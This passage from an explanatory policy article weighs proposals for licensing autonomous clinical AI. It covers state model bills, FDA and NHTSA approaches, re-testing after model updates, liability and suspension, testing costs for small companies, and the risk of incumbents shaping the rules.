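Two groups that favor lighter regulation have drafted state bills. The *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill from ALEC, an association of conservative state legislators, would make autonomous clinical AI a new class of health care provider licensed by states, instead of a "federally regulated commercial device." The Cicero Institute's *Unleashing Clinical AI* promotes the idea as a way for start-ups to avoid waiting years for device clearance. But states cannot decide what federal law counts as a device, so a company with one of these licenses might still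 need FDA authorization. The Healthy Technology Act would require authorization from both the state and the FDA.

| Proposal | What the AI would have to show | Who would decide | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA discussion paper | Benchmark results and clinical confirmation, scaled to risk | The FDA | Comments closed |
| NHTSA competency standards | Passes in objective driving tests | The maker, certifying its own vehicle | Rulemaking under way |
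| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Driving that is safe and legal without human monitoring | The transport secretary | Law passed; full operation planned for 2027 |
| Healthy Technology Act | No test beyond FDA authorization | The FDA and state legislatures | In committee |
| Bressman and colleagues | Exams, then supervised practice | A federal board, with the FDA and state medical boards | Published proposal |
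| Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel | Exam scores at the human median, then supervised practice | A new federal office | Published proposal |

### What an exam can measure

Language models were already getting passing scores on questions from the medical licensing exam in 2023, so the written part of these plans would stop few current products. Regulators can learn more from a person's score than from a model's, because someone who passes has usually spent years around patients and learned other things, such as how a person looks when he is about to collapse. A model can earn the same score without that experience.

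The licensing decision therefore depends mostly on the supervised period, but reviewers could miss questions the AI failed to ask, as in Utah. The FDA's idea of using actors as patients solves this, because the tester knows each actor's symptoms in advance and can count how often the AI discovers them.

Another weakness is that published test questions may already be in a model's training data. The FDA recognizes this risk, and a serious licensing exam would need secret questions that are replaced regularly.

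No exam of practical length can reliably detect very rare errors, just as a small robotaxi fleet can't drive enough miles to reveal them. Some professional work also has no correct answer to grade against. A sensible investment portfolio can lose money for three years, and two good lawyers can disagree about whether to settle a case. Medicine and driving are easier places to start because people agree on the basic goals of keeping patients alive and avoiding collisions.

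A license would also have to cover a particular product for a particular job. The federal government's voluntary review of the most powerful AI models before release concerns national security and does not authorize a model to work in any profession. Bergman objects that such a review covers the model, while the danger to patients comes from how a clinic uses it.

### What happens to the license after an update

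A doctor changes little in the month after she passes her exams, but an AI company can replace its model overnight. If the company that holds the license rents the model from another company, it may have no say in the change. UpDoc's published plan for changes leaves out such a replacement.

Bressman and colleagues would rerun the exams every year. A yearly test is too slow on its own, since a developer may replace a model twice within a year and patients could spend months with a version that no one had examined. Repeating the tests whenever the model changes would make more sense, and the FDA is considering a similar approach that would compare a modified device's results with the original's. Innolitics suggests rerunning a set of tests every night to catch unannounced changes by the model's supplier. Automation makes this affordable, though nightly tests can't include clinicians or actors.

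The FDA has also suggested a voluntary master file, in which a developer would confidentially give the agency details of its model's training and known medical failures, along with commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that the file would not authorize the model for any use. The agency concedes that developers have little incentive to disclose so much.

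### Who loses the license after an error

A medical board can suspend a careless doctor, which makes other doctors more careful because they fear losing their livelihood. An AI system has no livelihood to lose, so the penalty must fall on a company. Under Bressman's plan, a digital board could put an AI on probation, require a fix, or restrict or revoke its license. The board would list its decisions in a public database.

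His plan divides liability according to how independently the AI works. The clinician and the hospital would be liable for high-risk work done under supervision, and the developer for low-risk work the AI does alone. This is logical, but it leaves the supervising doctor responsible for the most dangerous mistakes of a system she did not build, which provider groups told the FDA they don't want. The British Act is clearer. While the car drives itself, the company is responsible for the driving, not the person in the seat.

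In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial on Bressman's article, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call his idea "a clever thought experiment." They see responsibility for errors as an unsolved problem and doubt that medical boards have the expertise to judge AI. They also expect that a central regulator would still have to check systems for dangers before use. Bressman's plan partly meets this last concern by keeping the FDA in charge of the first assessment and giving later discipline to state boards.

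Suspending an AI can also disrupt service more widely than suspending a person. A suspended doctor's patients can see another doctor, but if a board suspends an AI that serves 300 rural clinics, all of them lose the service on the same day. A regulator may hesitate for that reason. Partial penalties are more practical. A board could, for example, withdraw the AI's permission to renew blood thinners but still let it handle allergy tablets. NHTSA's terms for Zoox let the agency restrict the service or order every vehicle to stop.

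Some of the same researchers doubt that a human should stay in charge for long. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports on an opinion article co-written by Emanuel. The article predicts that autonomous AI will be ready for some medical work by 2030 and that human oversight may make results worse. John Whyte of the American Medical Association responds that nobody with chest pain wants a language model to treat them in the emergency room. If Emanuel is right, a license for the AI becomes more important, because no doctor's license will cover its decisions.

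### Who could afford the test

Testing costs about the same for a small company as for a large one, and how easily a small company can afford it depends on how rare a harm the regulator wants to rule out. Suppose a doctor needs ten minutes to review a case and costs $200 an hour. Reviewing 1,250 cases, as in the first two phases of Doctronic's pilot, would cost about $42,000, which most start-ups could afford. To show with 95% confidence that serious harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, a company would need about 30,000 cases with no serious harm, and reviewing them would cost about $1 million. It would have to pay for testing again for each new kind of work, and perhaps after a major update.

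A licensing office could reduce the burden by charging small businesses lower fees, as the FDA already does for device reviews. The FDA is considering shared benchmarks, so that each company would not have to invent and defend its own. A published test would also spare a company like Limbic some of the uncertainty that slowed the first companies in the study by Stern, one of Bressman's co-authors.

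A national license might help small companies more than large ones, because small companies are less able to pay for approval in each state. AI health companies are already lobbying for one, according to GRIP's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions*. They would gain less if the federal test were expensive and states still added their own conditions. Bergman's proposal would let states keep control over supervision and what licensed AI may do.

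Incumbents could also influence the tests. NHTSA has invited driverless car companies to its Ohio research center to help develop its competency tests. The agency needs their data, but companies that can spare engineers for three years will have more say than those that can't, and a test could favor the sensors and streets those companies already use. Publishing the proposed tests with the evidence for them would let smaller rivals and safety groups object before the rules become final.

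Doctors on a licensing board also have an interest in limiting competition from AI. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) tries to keep them from acting on it by seating technologists beside clinicians and requiring a two-thirds vote for any rule that narrows what AI may do or limits entry to the market. But that requirement would let a minority of the board block a restriction after patients had been hurt. It would be better to let a simple majority pass restrictions, so that the board could act quickly, but require it to publish its evidence for each restriction and let companies challenge the restriction in court.
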